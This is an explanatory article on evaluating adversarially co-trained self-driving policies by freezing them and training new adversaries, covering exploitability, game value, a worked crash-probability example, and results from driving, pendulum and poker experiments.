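# Testing co-trained driving policies with freshly trained adversaries

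## Driving policies trained against adversarial traffic

Adversarial co-training teaches software to drive in simulation by training two learning programs, either together or in turns. One controls the car. The other controls some of the traffic around it and earns reward when the car crashes, stalls or otherwise does badly. The resulting driver is called a co-trained policy, and its developers hope it will handle dangerous situations that are too rare in recorded traffic to learn from. One way to test it is to freeze its parameters and train a new opponent, called a fresh adversary, from scratch to defeat it. How much the fresh adversary worsens the driving is a measure of the weaknesses that remain after co-training.

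### Learning to drive in simulation

A driving policy is the learned function that maps what the car observes to steering, braking and acceleration, or in some systems to a planned path. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a small one, a neural network with about 600,000 parameters. Ten times per simulated second, the network receives the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the positions of the 200 nearest pieces of road, the state of the traffic lights, the car's own size and speed, and the next two points on its route. It then picks one of 13 steering angles and one of 7 accelerations.

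The policy learns the rule that connects observations to actions by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. The program drives, the simulator gives a reward or penalty after each step, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that actions which led to a higher total become more likely. In the system of Sisask and colleagues, the car receives 0.25 for each route point it reaches. The penalty for a collision is up to 1 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second, so a crash at 10 m/s can cancel the reward for eight route points. Leaving the road, crossing a red light and accelerating harshly also bring penalties. The policy learns whatever behaviour raises its total reward, even if the designers did not want it. For example, the simulator drew red lights as lines across the entering lane only, and the policy sometimes drove round them through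 the oncoming lane.

This kind of training takes far more driving, and far more crashes, than anyone could allow on a real road. One of the Tartu group's two policies trained on 630 years' worth of simulated driving in at most ten days, on a single graphics processor.

The simulator also has to supply the other traffic, and the simplest way is to replay a recording. This works as long as the car does what the recorded car did. If it does something else, the replayed vehicles can't react. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, collected 2,636 situations in which the car departs from the recording. When they replayed the other vehicles anyway, the car collided with at least one of them in 83.46% of the situations. They had picked situations where the departure would cause trouble, so this figure doesn't estimate how often replay fails in general.

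Closed-loop simulation removes the fault by letting the other vehicles react. At each step, the policy chooses the car's next move and the simulator chooses every other vehicle's, both using the map and everything that has happened so far. The moves take effect together, and the results inform the next step's choices. The term is not always used this way. *DriveE2E* (2025) has "closed-loop" in its title and gives the car newly simulated observations, but the other vehicles follow recorded paths. Co-training needs traffic that reacts to the car, because otherwise the traffic can't learn to exploit it.

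### The co-training game

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, describe adversarial training as a game between a defender, which is the driving policy, and an attacker, which controls the traffic. Stripped of the choice of starting situation, the game is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi}\;J(\theta,\psi)$$

Here J is the driver's expected total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The driver adjusts its parameters θ to increase J, while the attacker adjusts its parameters ψ to decrease it. The game is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses. It is often easier to discuss the driver's loss, meaning the negative of its reward, or simply the share of episodes that end in a crash.

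The training procedure comes from robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted controllers that would still work when the world differed from the simulator, for instance in friction or weight. They treated every such difference as an extra force on the machine and trained a second network, the adversary, to find the most harmful forces. At each step the controller received a reward r and the adversary received −r. They used a pendulum on a cart and simulated figures that hop, swim, run and walk.

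A two-car example shows how this carries over to driving. In Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, the adversary drives the lead car on a highway and the driving policy follows behind. With the alternating procedure of Pinto and colleagues, one round would go like this:

1. Hold the lead car's policy fixed. Let the two cars drive a batch of episodes, and record what the follower observed, what it did and what reward it got.
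2. Update the follower's parameters on those records, then repeat with new episodes for a set number of updates. The follower gets better at keeping its distance from this particular lead car.
3. Now hold the follower fixed. Drive new episodes and record them from the lead car's side, with the sign of the reward reversed.
4. Update the lead car for a set number of updates. Perhaps it discovers that a gentle slowdown followed by a hard stop catches the follower out.
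5. Start the next round with the updated pair.

Pinto's group started both networks from random parameters and ran 500 such rounds for every machine except the pendulum, which needed 100. The training adversary is the adversary that the policy faced during training, in all its versions.

Later work varies this procedure. Kuutti and colleagues update both cars at the same time and train one follower against several lead cars in parallel. ADV-0, the method of *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), still alternates between attacker and driver, but trains the attacker first. A traffic model proposes several paths for a nearby vehicle. ADV-0 estimates how well the current driver would handle each path and updates the model to favor those it would handle worst. The driver then trains in the resulting traffic.

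The adversary needs limits for training to be useful. Pinto and colleagues noted that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the other side from doing its task. On a road, such an adversary might ram the policy's car from a blind spot. Mei and colleagues explain that these attacks make the driver excessively cautious, because every action ends in the same large penalty and the driver can't learn which was better. They therefore want only situations that at least one possible policy could survive. The ARC experiments use physical limits for the same purpose. The lead car stays between 12 and 30 m/s and brakes at no more than 6 m/s², which is meant to ensure that the follower can always avoid a crash. The set of behaviours open to an adversary is its adversary class, and good results against one class don't guarantee good results against a wider one.

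### Interpreting a good score

If a driver scores well against its training adversary at the end of co-training, the driver may be strong. But the adversary may also be weak, because it trained too little or, as Kuutti and colleagues warn, got stuck repeating one strategy. Or the two may have adapted to each other, so that the driver can handle this adversary's habits and little else. A bad score is just as hard to interpret. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that it can come from either a weak driver or a strong adversary.

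The same paper illustrates mutual adaptation with a robot that is learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and walks very well. Without the wind, it still leans and may topple, and wind from the south would be worse. The robot's training score doesn't reflect this weakness because every training walk was in a north wind.

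Training the robot and the adversary in turns is meant to keep the robot from overfitting to one adversary, which is the reason Pinto and colleagues gave for not keeping the adversary fixed. Once the robot leans north, the adversary is rewarded for blowing from the south. But the adversary has to find that new direction, and when it does, the robot may just lean south and lose its ability to handle wind from the north. Vinitsky and colleagues cite an old game theory result on a variant of rock-paper-scissors, in which players who keep responding to each other's last strategy cycle through strategies without settling. They instead train the robot against several adversaries at once, so that leaning in one direction won't work against all of them.

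This sort of overfitting also occurs in simple computer games. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) found it by comparing pairs of players that had trained together with pairs whose members came from separate training runs.

A policy may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker because that attacker is harder, rather than because the policy has overfitted to familiar ones. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* provides an example. Policies trained against a generator labelled "Heuristic" crashed in 27.9% of runs against that generator and 33.1% against ADV-0, in a version that picks harmful paths without any further learning. Policies trained only in replayed traffic, without either attacker, crashed in 31.0% and 37.4% of runs. Their gap is slightly larger, which suggests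 that ADV-0 was the harder opponent and that the first group's gap need not be due to overfitting.

### Four tests of a co-trained policy

Researchers can put a finished policy through four kinds of test, which differ in what the opponent knows about the policy.

| Test | Traffic in the test | Its relation to the policy | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training adversary | The adversary from the policy's own training | The two trained together | The adversary may be weak, or the two adapted to each other |
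| Swap test | An adversary from another training run | It never trained against this policy | It may miss this policy's particular faults |
| Fresh adversary | A new adversary | It trained after the freeze, to defeat this policy | Its training may have failed or stopped too soon |
| No adapting opponent | A fixed scenario suite, or ordinary traffic | Nothing in it learns to defeat the policy | The policy may fail in situations that never came up |

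Swap tests require no new training because the adversaries already exist, and they can expose weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues found that robots trained with a single adversary did far worse against adversaries from other runs. But an adversary from another run learned to exploit a different policy's weaknesses, so it finds the tested policy's faults only by luck.

To test a finished driving policy with a fresh adversary, the researcher runs steps 3 and 4 of the round above at length with a new network and never returns to step 1. This is an easier problem than co-training because the driving policy no longer changes. Lanctot and colleagues observe that once the other players are fixed, any reinforcement learning algorithm can look for the best response, which here is the adversary in the class that does the most damage to this one policy. The search may miss that adversary, so the damage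 a fresh adversary does is a lower bound on the worst case, apart from sampling error. The theoretical quantity behind the test is exploitability, the policy's loss against its best response beyond what even the best possible driver would suffer. The test is as old as the method, since Pinto and colleagues also trained an adversary against each finished controller with the controller held fixed.

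The fourth kind of test uses a fixed scenario suite, a set of situations chosen in advance and identical for every policy. The other vehicles may replay recordings, follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, or run on a learned model of human driving, as in *nuPlan-R* (2025). Vehicles of the last two kinds brake when the policy's car cuts in front of them, but none of the vehicles adapts by trying different ways of cutting in until it finds one the policy cannot handle.

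Crash rates per distance or per encounter in ordinary traffic have the same limitation, and "ordinary" can mean several things. Sisask and colleagues quote a figure of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents for Gigaflow, an earlier system. Gigaflow learned by self-play, in traffic made up of copies of its own policy, and the figure comes from such traffic too. Each copy pursues its own reward and gains nothing by making another fail. A policy could therefore drive a very long way among its copies without an incident and still have a weakness that a hostile driver would quickly find.

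### A worst case, not typical traffic

Most road users do not want a crash. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, point out that merging and crossing an intersection are not zero-sum, because both drivers can benefit. In their model, each car has its own cost function that penalizes danger, discomfort and delay, so a driver who forces a collision is penalized too.

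An adversary rewarded only for the other side's losses has no reason to avoid outcomes that are bad for both. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025). In their example, a small cooperative game, the adversary has one move that leaves both players at −1 whatever the partner does. It plays that move every time, so the partner learns nothing. To prevent this, they require the adversary's behaviour to be the best reply to something its partner might do. For driving, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already added a cooperative part to the adversary's reward. Kuutti and colleagues kept the lead car hostile and changed the following car's training instead. In a purely competitive game, their follower either became over-cautious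 or forgot how to drive behind a normal car, so they penalised it for departing from its earlier driving behaviour.

A fresh-adversary test measures how badly a policy can do within the adversary class, not how often such failures happen. A policy with a poor result might drive for years without meeting the situation that defeats it. How much a poor result matters on the road depends mostly on what the class allows. If it allows only things that real drivers sometimes do through error or inattention, the result matters even without malicious drivers, because a lead car that stops dead is just as hard to avoid when its driver was looking at a phone.

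## What a best response measures in theory

A fresh-adversary test usually produces a single number, such as the share of episodes that ended in a crash. Some of those crashes would have happened to any driver, the rest are due to faults of this particular policy, and the adversary may have missed worse faults. Game theory defines each of these quantities exactly, but they are easy to compute only in small games.

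### Definitions

Let π be a driving policy, α an adversary and A the adversary class. L(π, α) is the driver's expected loss when the two meet, for instance the probability of a crash. The best response α\* is the adversary in the class that makes this loss largest, and the worst-case loss W is the loss it causes:

$$\alpha^*(\pi)\in\arg\max_{\alpha\in A}L(\pi,\alpha),\qquad W(\pi)=\max_{\alpha\in A}L(\pi,\alpha)$$

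Even an excellent driver may have a high worst-case loss if the class allows very dangerous behaviour. The game value v is the lowest worst-case loss that any driver can achieve, and exploitability E is the distance between a given policy and that optimum:

$$v=\min_{\pi}\max_{\alpha\in A}L(\pi,\alpha),\qquad E(\pi)=W(\pi)-v$$

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero only if no other driver has a lower worst case.

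Game theorists often score a pair of players rather than one. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use a quantity called NashConv, which adds up how far each player falls short of the game value against a best response. For a driver and an adversary it comes to

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi,\alpha)=\big[W(\pi)-v\big]+\big[v-\min_{\pi'}L(\pi',\alpha)\big]=W(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}L(\pi',\alpha)$$

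The first bracket is the driver's exploitability. The second is the adversary's, meaning how far below v a driver could push its loss by specialising against this one adversary. The game value cancels out, so researchers can calculate NashConv without solving the game. Timbers and colleagues use "exploitability" for NashConv divided by the number of players, while *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses it for the undivided sum. Only the driver's exploitability, E(π), matters for a test of one frozen policy.

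Martin and Sandholm get the same sum by adding up each player's regret, which is the most that player could gain by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays fixed. If α is the training adversary, its regret is W(π) − L(π, α), which equals the overfitting gap that a perfect fresh adversary would measure.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a driver faces two dangers. The car ahead may brake hard, or a car in the next lane may cut in. The driver can either keep a long gap, which helps if the car ahead brakes but invites cut-ins, or drive closer and stay ready to swerve. The crash probabilities are as follows.

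| Driver | Hard braking | Cut-in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps a long gap | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| Always ready to swerve | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Long gap 41.7% of the time, at random | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

To find the best random mix, let p be the share of episodes in which the driver keeps a long gap. Hard braking then causes a crash with probability 2p + 25(1 − p) percent, and a cut-in with probability 30p + 5(1 − p) percent. As p rises, braking becomes less dangerous and cut-ins become more dangerous, so the worst-case crash probability is lowest where the two probabilities are equal, at p = 20/48, or 41.7%. Either attack then succeeds 15.4% of the time, which is the game value.

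Randomising works because the adversary can learn how often the driver keeps a long gap but not what the driver will do next. If the adversary could see the choice before acting, it would cut in on every long gap and brake in front of every driver who was ready to swerve. The driver's best option would then be to always be ready to swerve, which would lead to a crash 25% of the time. A deterministic driver can also do no better than 25%. On a real road other drivers can see a long gap, so 25% may well be the fairer benchmark.

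Now suppose the driver co-trained only against hard braking. The driver learns to keep a long gap and finishes training with a 2% crash rate. A fresh adversary that can use both attacks discovers the cut-in and causes crashes in 30% of episodes. The overfitting gap is 30 − 2 = 28 points. The exploitability is 30 − 15.4 = 14.6 points, or 5 points if only deterministic drivers count.

The overfitting gap is larger than the exploitability because the driver's 2% training loss is below the game value, the lowest loss any driver can guarantee against the strongest adversary. The 13.4-point difference between the two reflects the weakness of the training adversary. The overfitting gap can also be smaller than the exploitability. A driver that met both attacks in training could still get stuck on the long gap. If it crashes in 30% of episodes against both the strongest training attack and the fresh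 adversary, its overfitting gap is zero, but its exploitability is still 14.6 points.

Adding the cut-in to the training does not guarantee a good driver either, because the driver and the adversary may cycle, like the robot and the wind in the previous section. The driver then alternates between keeping a long gap and being ready to swerve. If training stops just after one of the driver's turns, the observed crash rate is 2% or 5%, but the frozen driver's true worst case is 30% or 25%.

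### Searching with ordinary reinforcement learning

As the previous section noted, ordinary reinforcement learning can look for the best response once the driver stops changing. A short formula explains why. Suppose the traffic is in state s, the driver takes action a and the adversary takes action b, and the simulator then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). Once the policy π no longer changes, the adversary can treat it as part of the simulator:

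$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

The sum averages over the frozen driver's possible actions, so the result depends only on the state and the adversary's own action, as in the ordinary problem of learning to drive among vehicles that follow fixed rules. The adversary's reward is the driver's loss, and the optimal solution of this single-agent problem is the best response. If the driving policy has a memory, the state has to include its contents. If the adversary can't observe everything that determines the driver's next move, the best response is harder to find, but the problem still has only one learner.

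The problem is also simpler because an adversary that can observe the full state doesn't need to randomise against a frozen driver, whereas the driver in the example does need to randomise. Mixing braking with cut-ins against the long-gap driver gives a weighted average of 2% and 30%, which can't exceed 30%.

The definition of an adversary class includes what the adversary may observe. In the poker experiments by Timbers and colleagues, the learned attacker knows the opponent's policy but must not see the opponent's cards. It infers from the opponent's play which cards the opponent could hold, and searches over those. An attacker that saw the cards would do more damage than any legitimate best response. The equivalent in driving would be an adversary that sees the outcome of the driver's random choice before the car has moved.

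### Splitting the measured loss

No general guarantee says that reinforcement learning with neural networks will find the best response in a problem as large as traffic. Write α̂ for the adversary that a researcher actually obtains, and S for its shortfall, the loss that the best response would have caused on top. The measured loss is then

$$L(\pi,\hat\alpha)=v+E(\pi)-S,\qquad S=W(\pi)-L(\pi,\hat\alpha)\ge 0$$

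If the fresh adversary in the example ends up cutting in 80% of the time and braking the rest, the long-gap driver crashes in 24.4% of episodes. A true best response would make it crash in 30%, so the adversary's shortfall, S, is 5.6 points. Of that 30%, 15.4 points are unavoidable for any driver, and the other 14.6 are this driver's exploitability. If the adversary never discovers the cut-in, the measured crash rate is 2% and S is 28 points.

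Since S is never negative, a learned adversary that stays within its class gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A high crash rate proves a weakness, but a low one may only mean that the search failed. For example, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that standard adversaries trained from scratch to produce traffic paths did not converge in preliminary experiments, so the driver would have looked safe if tested against them.

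Lower bounds are also a poor basis for ranking policies. Suppose one policy crashes in 20% of episodes against its fresh adversary and another crashes in 30% against its own. The second policy's worst-case crash rate is at least 30%. The first policy's could be 20%, or it could be 60% if training failed to find a much stronger adversary.

Calculating exploitability from worst-case loss also requires the game value v, which nobody knows for realistic traffic. Any driver's true worst-case loss is at least v, so a proof that some rival driver crashes at most 10% of the time against any adversary would show that v is no higher than 10%. A 10% crash rate in the rival's own tests would not prove this, because the adversary in those tests may also have fallen short of a best response.

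Enlarging the class of adversaries can only raise the worst-case loss, but it can also raise the game value, so exploitability may rise or fall. If the class includes an attack that no driver can survive, every driver's worst-case loss is 100% and so is the game value, which makes every driver's exploitability zero. Limiting the adversary so that crashes stay avoidable prevents this. Timbers and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where a strong program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They propose looking at how much training an attacker needs as well as how much damage it does.

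### Learned and exact best responses in card games

Measuring the shortfall in practice requires a game small enough for an exact calculation. Timbers and colleagues used Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. Their attacker looks ahead by sampling possible continuations of the game, guided by estimates of which moves are promising and who is likely to win. It improves those estimates by playing against the frozen opponent.

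Against an opponent that moved at random, an attacker that stored a separate estimate for every situation reached 99.6% of the true NashConv in Leduc poker and 97.4% in Liar's Dice. An attacker that used a neural network instead reached 85.9% and 94.2%. Against an opponent trained by reinforcement learning, the neural attacker reached 93.3% and 96.8%. The neural attacker therefore missed between 3% and 14% of the true NashConv in games that are tiny compared with traffic.

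The trained opponent was slightly more exploitable than random play in both games, but a conventional match would not have shown how bad it was. In Leduc poker, it lost by an average of 0.72 points a game to CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium strategy, while the attacker trained specifically against it won about 2.2 points a game, averaged over the two seats. A strong general opponent is not necessarily good at exposing a particular player's faults, as the two-by-two example shows. An equilibrium adversary there brakes 52.1% of the time and cuts in otherwise, which makes every driver crash in 15.4% of episodes, including the badly flawed one that always keeps a long gap.

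Timbers and colleagues ran a larger test on two-player Texas hold'em, with about 4 × 10¹³ distinguishable situations. They chose opponents so simple that they could calculate the exact answer by hand. They also ran local best response, an older method that looks only a little way ahead and uses a rule of thumb designed for poker.

| Frozen opponent | Learned attacker, share of true figure | Local best response, share of true figure |
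|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The learned attacker missed almost a third of the damage it could have done to a player that always calls. The older method did well against that player because its rule of thumb matches how the player behaves, but it did badly against random play, where the rule doesn't fit. Taking the better attacker for each opponent would have found at least 98.9% of the possible damage every time. This is always valid because the highest of several lower bounds is still a lower bound. It is also a good reason to attack a driving policy with more than one kind of adversary.

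Timbers and colleagues also found a case where giving an attacker more actions made it weaker. Local best response sometimes did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also choose among raises, even though it could have ignored the raises. In theory, a wider class of attackers never reduces the worst-case loss, but an imperfect search can find a lower loss in the wider class.

These percentages don't carry over to driving. An attacker that finds 94% of the damage in Liar's Dice might find a very different share on a simulated motorway. Nobody has an exact answer for a driving policy in full traffic, though exact answers do exist for simplified vehicles.

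### Computing the game value for simple vehicles

Control engineers have a method for calculating what the best possible driver can achieve against the worst possible disturbance. It is called Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, and it works backwards from the crash. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the version for a system that moves in discrete steps. Let x be the current state, u the driver's control, d the disturbance and f the rule that gives the next state. A margin g(x) is negative if the state counts as a failure. The safety value V then satisfies

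$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_{u}\min_{d}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

For one car following another, the state could consist of the gap and the two speeds, and g could be the gap itself. The computer lays a grid over all combinations of these three numbers and starts by setting V equal to the present gap. At each grid point, it finds the lead car's most harmful reply to each braking or acceleration that the follower might choose, and looks up V in the state that results. It then sets V to the follower's best result or the present gap, whichever is smaller. After one pass, V is the minimum gap that the follower can guarantee over the next step, and each further pass adds a step. The computer repeats this until the numbers stop changing. If V(x) is then zero or more, the follower can avoid a crash forever, and if it is negative, the lead car can force one.

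The order of max and min in the equation means that the disturbance is chosen after the control is known. Randomising therefore doesn't help the driver, and the result corresponds to the 25% in the worked example rather than the 15.4%.

*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines separate safety values for a given policy facing a given adversary, a given policy facing its worst adversary, and the best policy facing its worst adversary. Together, these values can be used to split the measured loss into parts for each starting position. Suppose that even the best policy can't avoid a crash from 50 of 1,000 starting positions. A best response can make the frozen policy crash from 200, and a learned adversary makes it crash from 160. The game value is then 5%, the policy's exploitability is 15 points and the adversary's shortfall is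 4 points, so the measured loss is 5 + 15 − 4 = 16%.

Li and colleagues also prove that, in one form of alternating training, the policy's safety values never get worse in any round and converge to those of the best policy. In each round, the algorithm freezes the policy, calculates its exact safety value against the worst adversary, and then improves the policy, assuming the adversary will reply to every new action. This amounts to co-training with a perfect fresh adversary in every round. The proof is for a finite number of states and actions. It doesn't apply to the version for continuous problems, which replaces the exact calculation with a neural adversary that takes a few learning steps at a time.

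Grids quickly become impractical as variables are added. With 50 points along each axis, three variables need 125,000 grid points and six need more than 15 billion. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit of such methods at five or six state variables. A single car's position, heading and speed take up four, so two cars on an open road are about the most a grid can handle. The Tartu policy described earlier observes up to 63 nearby objects.

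### Approximating the value by learning

For larger systems, researchers replace the grid with neural networks. One network, the critic, estimates the safety value. A second chooses the safest control according to that estimate, and a third chooses the most dangerous disturbance. ISAACS, a 2023 method, trains a controller and a worst-case disturbance together in this way. However, Wang and colleagues point out that such methods mostly lack convergence guarantees and can oscillate during training.

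MAGICS, a method from Wang and colleagues, changes the learning rules so that the disturbance learns faster than the controller and stays close to a best response as the controller changes. The critic's updates also account for how the controller and the disturbance will react to them. Wang and colleagues prove that, with these changes, training converges to a minimax equilibrium if it starts close enough to one.

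The equilibrium is local, so neither side gains from small changes to its network. This is much weaker than zero exploitability. An adversary that has learned to brake at the worst moment may do worse if it brakes slightly earlier, later or more gently. It then counts as locally optimal, even if a cut-in would be far more dangerous. Gradual learning may never get from braking to the cut-in.

The MAGICS results suggest that an adversary trained alongside a controller can fall short of a best response. In one experiment, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while a disturbance pushed against it. Wang and colleagues played controllers and disturbances from different training methods against each other for 500 games per pairing. One MAGICS controller failed in 21.2% of games against the disturbance it was trained with and 32.6% against a disturbance from a simplified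 version of the method. Apart from sampling error, its worst-case failure rate is therefore at least 32.6%, and its training partner was at least 11 percentage points short of a best response.

Oh and colleagues tested frozen controllers on another simulated pendulum, which has only two state variables. Each controller had a safety filter, a program that overrides unsafe commands. For each filter, they recorded the controlled pendulum's behavior at every point of a grid, then computed the best-response disturbance numerically. None of the three filters failed from any of 20 starting positions near the edge of the region it treated as safe. On a problem this small, the shortfall is close to zero, apart from error due to the grid's coarseness, so passing this test is much stronger evidence than passing one with a learned adversary.

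Oh and colleagues' second system was a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, too many to solve on a grid. They trained a disturbance against many controllers, because a disturbance that is optimal against one equilibrium controller may be weak against others. With pushes of up to 50 newtons, the robot stayed up in all 50 trials with the new learned filter, in 38% with an older type of filter and in 16% with none. But the new filter uses the same disturbance network to predict the worst push before approving a command. The 100% is therefore closer to a score against a training adversary than against a fresh one, and the robot's exploitability could be considerable.

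*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) compares learned values with exact ones for a simple car. The car moves at a constant 1 m/s, steers left or right and has to avoid a circular obstacle. In one version the disturbance can reverse the steering, and in the other it can push the car sideways or along its path. The learning program saw only images, not the car's coordinates. It had to learn a model of how the images change, then search that model for the worst plausible outcome. Because the car has only three state variables, Seo and Bajcsy could compute the true set of unsafe states on a grid.

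The learned value missed 4.6% of the unsafe states when the steering could reverse and 6.6% when the car could be pushed. A version that considered only expected outcomes missed 13.0% and 33.7%. A simpler alternative, which sampled ten possible outcomes and assumed the worst, missed only 2.6% and 1.7%. With pushes, however, it wrongly labeled 16.2% of the safe states unsafe, compared with 2.3% for the learned disturbance. These errors combine faults in the learned model, the value estimate and the disturbance, so they don't measure the attacker's shortfall alone. They do show that a learned worst case can be checked against the true one for a vehicle, provided the vehicle is this simple.

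### The theorems of ADV-0

ADV-0, the method from the previous section that alternates between updating a traffic model and a driver, comes with a theorem that these updates converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, a driver at equilibrium has zero exploitability. If the theorem covered real training runs, a freshly trained adversary could therefore do no better against the driver than the one it trained with.

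The theorem concerns a modified game. The adversary pays a penalty for straying from natural traffic, equal to a constant τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If X is the traffic situation, Y a path for the attacking vehicle, G_ref the model of natural traffic and J the driver's return, the adversary's optimal distribution over paths is

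$$G^*(Y\mid X)\;\propto\;G_{\text{ref}}(Y\mid X)\,\exp\!\big(-J(\pi,Y)/\tau\big)$$

The optimal adversary in the modified game multiplies each path's natural probability by a factor that grows as the driver's return falls. If natural traffic contains nine hard brakings for every cut-in, losses are between 0 and 1, and τ is 0.1, this adversary cuts in 64.6% of the time against the driver who always keeps a long gap. It causes crashes in 20.1% of episodes, compared with 30% in the worst case without the penalty. An adversary without the penalty may therefore still be able to do more damage, even when the modified game has been solved perfectly.

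The proof shows that one round of ideal updates brings any two estimates of the driver's value closer together by a fixed factor, so repeating the updates leads to a single fixed point. This part is sound, but the step from the fixed point to a Nash equilibrium is doubtful. The update picks the driver's best single action, assuming the adversary will reply to it. In the two-by-two game without the penalty, this produces a driver who is always ready to swerve and an adversary that always brakes. This pair is not an equilibrium, because the driver could switch to the long gap and cut its crash rate from 25% to 2%. An appendix relies on a minimax theorem for drivers who randomise, which would lead to the 15.4% solution, but the update in the proof doesn't randomise.

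The theorem assumes exact inner optimisation and exact policy improvement, meaning that in every round the adversary reaches its optimum and then the driver does too. It therefore assumes there is no shortfall S, which is the main uncertainty in any real training run. In practice, the program chooses among 32 candidate paths. To save computing time, it scores each path against up to five recent recordings of the driver rather than letting the driver react. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* checks this shortcut with 12,800 full simulations. The attacks that the program chose left the driver with an average return of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for the most harmful candidates, which were themselves only the worst of a limited set. The theorem describes what ADV-0 would achieve with perfect optimisation and gives no figure for the exploitability of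 a policy from an actual training run.

A second theorem is meant to connect adversarial training with real roads. It gives a lower bound on the driver's return in real traffic, namely the return against the adversary minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi,P_{\text{real}})\;\ge\;J(\pi,P_\psi)-\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(G_\psi\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})\big]}$$

P_real and P_ψ are real and adversarial traffic, G_ψ is the trained adversary, V_max is the largest possible value and γ is the discount on later rewards. The proof assumes that the model of natural traffic closely matches real traffic. The bound is also on average performance in real traffic, so even a tight bound wouldn't limit exploitability.

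The bound is very loose. ADV-0 uses a γ of 0.99, which makes the penalty about 140 times V_max times the square root of the divergence. The paper lists a KL drift of 0.27 for a long training run. If that is the divergence in the formula, the penalty is about 73 times the largest return a driver could earn. The divergence would have to stay below about 0.0002 for the bound to rule out any outcome.

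## How a fresh-adversary test is run

To run the test, researchers freeze the policy, decide what the fresh adversary may do, choose its reward and starting weights, train many versions, pick the strongest and test it again on new episodes. Doing this well can reduce the adversary's shortfall, and some of the choices can change the final crash rate by tens of percentage points. In most of the driving experiments below, the adversary attacked an ordinary policy rather than a co-trained one, so these experiments are evidence about the test procedure, not about how well co-training works.

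### Freezing the policy

Freezing covers more than the network's parameters. Many policies rescale their observations using running averages, which must also stop changing. Any safety filter that can override the policy's commands is part of the frozen system. The test should also choose actions the same way the policy would when driving the car, either by sampling them at random, as in training, or by always taking the highest-rated action. The two methods can have different worst cases, as in the worked example.

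Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, ran a simple version of the whole procedure. They trained ten drivers on a simulated two-lane highway, each behind a rule-based car, and kept the one that crashed least in testing, with a crash rate of 0%. They then froze that driver and trained adversaries to control the car in front. Once per second, the adversary could change lanes, accelerate, slow down or do nothing. The trained adversaries caused a crash in 95% of episodes on average. The driver had never been run against an adversary before, so this result doesn't measure how exploitable a driver remains after co-training.

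### Keeping crashes avoidable

A crash reveals a fault in the driving policy only if a better driver could have avoided it. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) compares three programs that generate dangerous traffic in the same simulated setup. By its measure, 80% of the crashes from one program were avoidable, 79% from another and only 31% from the third. If the third program made a driver crash in 60% of episodes and the first in 30%, the third would cause twice as many crashes but fewer avoidable ones, in about 19% of episodes compared with 24% for the first.

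Limits on speed and braking can prevent unavoidable crashes, but only in combination with limits on position. Take two cars travelling at the same speed v. The lead car brakes at a rate a_l, and after a delay ρ the follower brakes at a rate a_f. If the lead car brakes at least as hard as the follower, the follower can stop in time only if the initial gap is at least

$$g_{\min}=v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2a_f}-\frac{v^2}{2a_l}$$

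If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and brake at 6 m/s², a follower that reacts after half a second needs a gap of 12.5 metres to avoid a collision. If the adversary may brake at 8 m/s², the follower needs 25.5 metres. A careful driver can keep that distance from a car that was in front all along. But if the adversary may cut in 5 metres ahead and brake at once, the follower can't avoid a collision by braking. The adversary class therefore needs a minimum cut-in gap as well as a braking limit.

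Doreste and colleagues also limit the adversary's position. It starts in front of the tested car, and the episode ends as soon as the tested car overtakes it. Otherwise the adversary could learn to ram the car from behind, which the driver could do nothing about.

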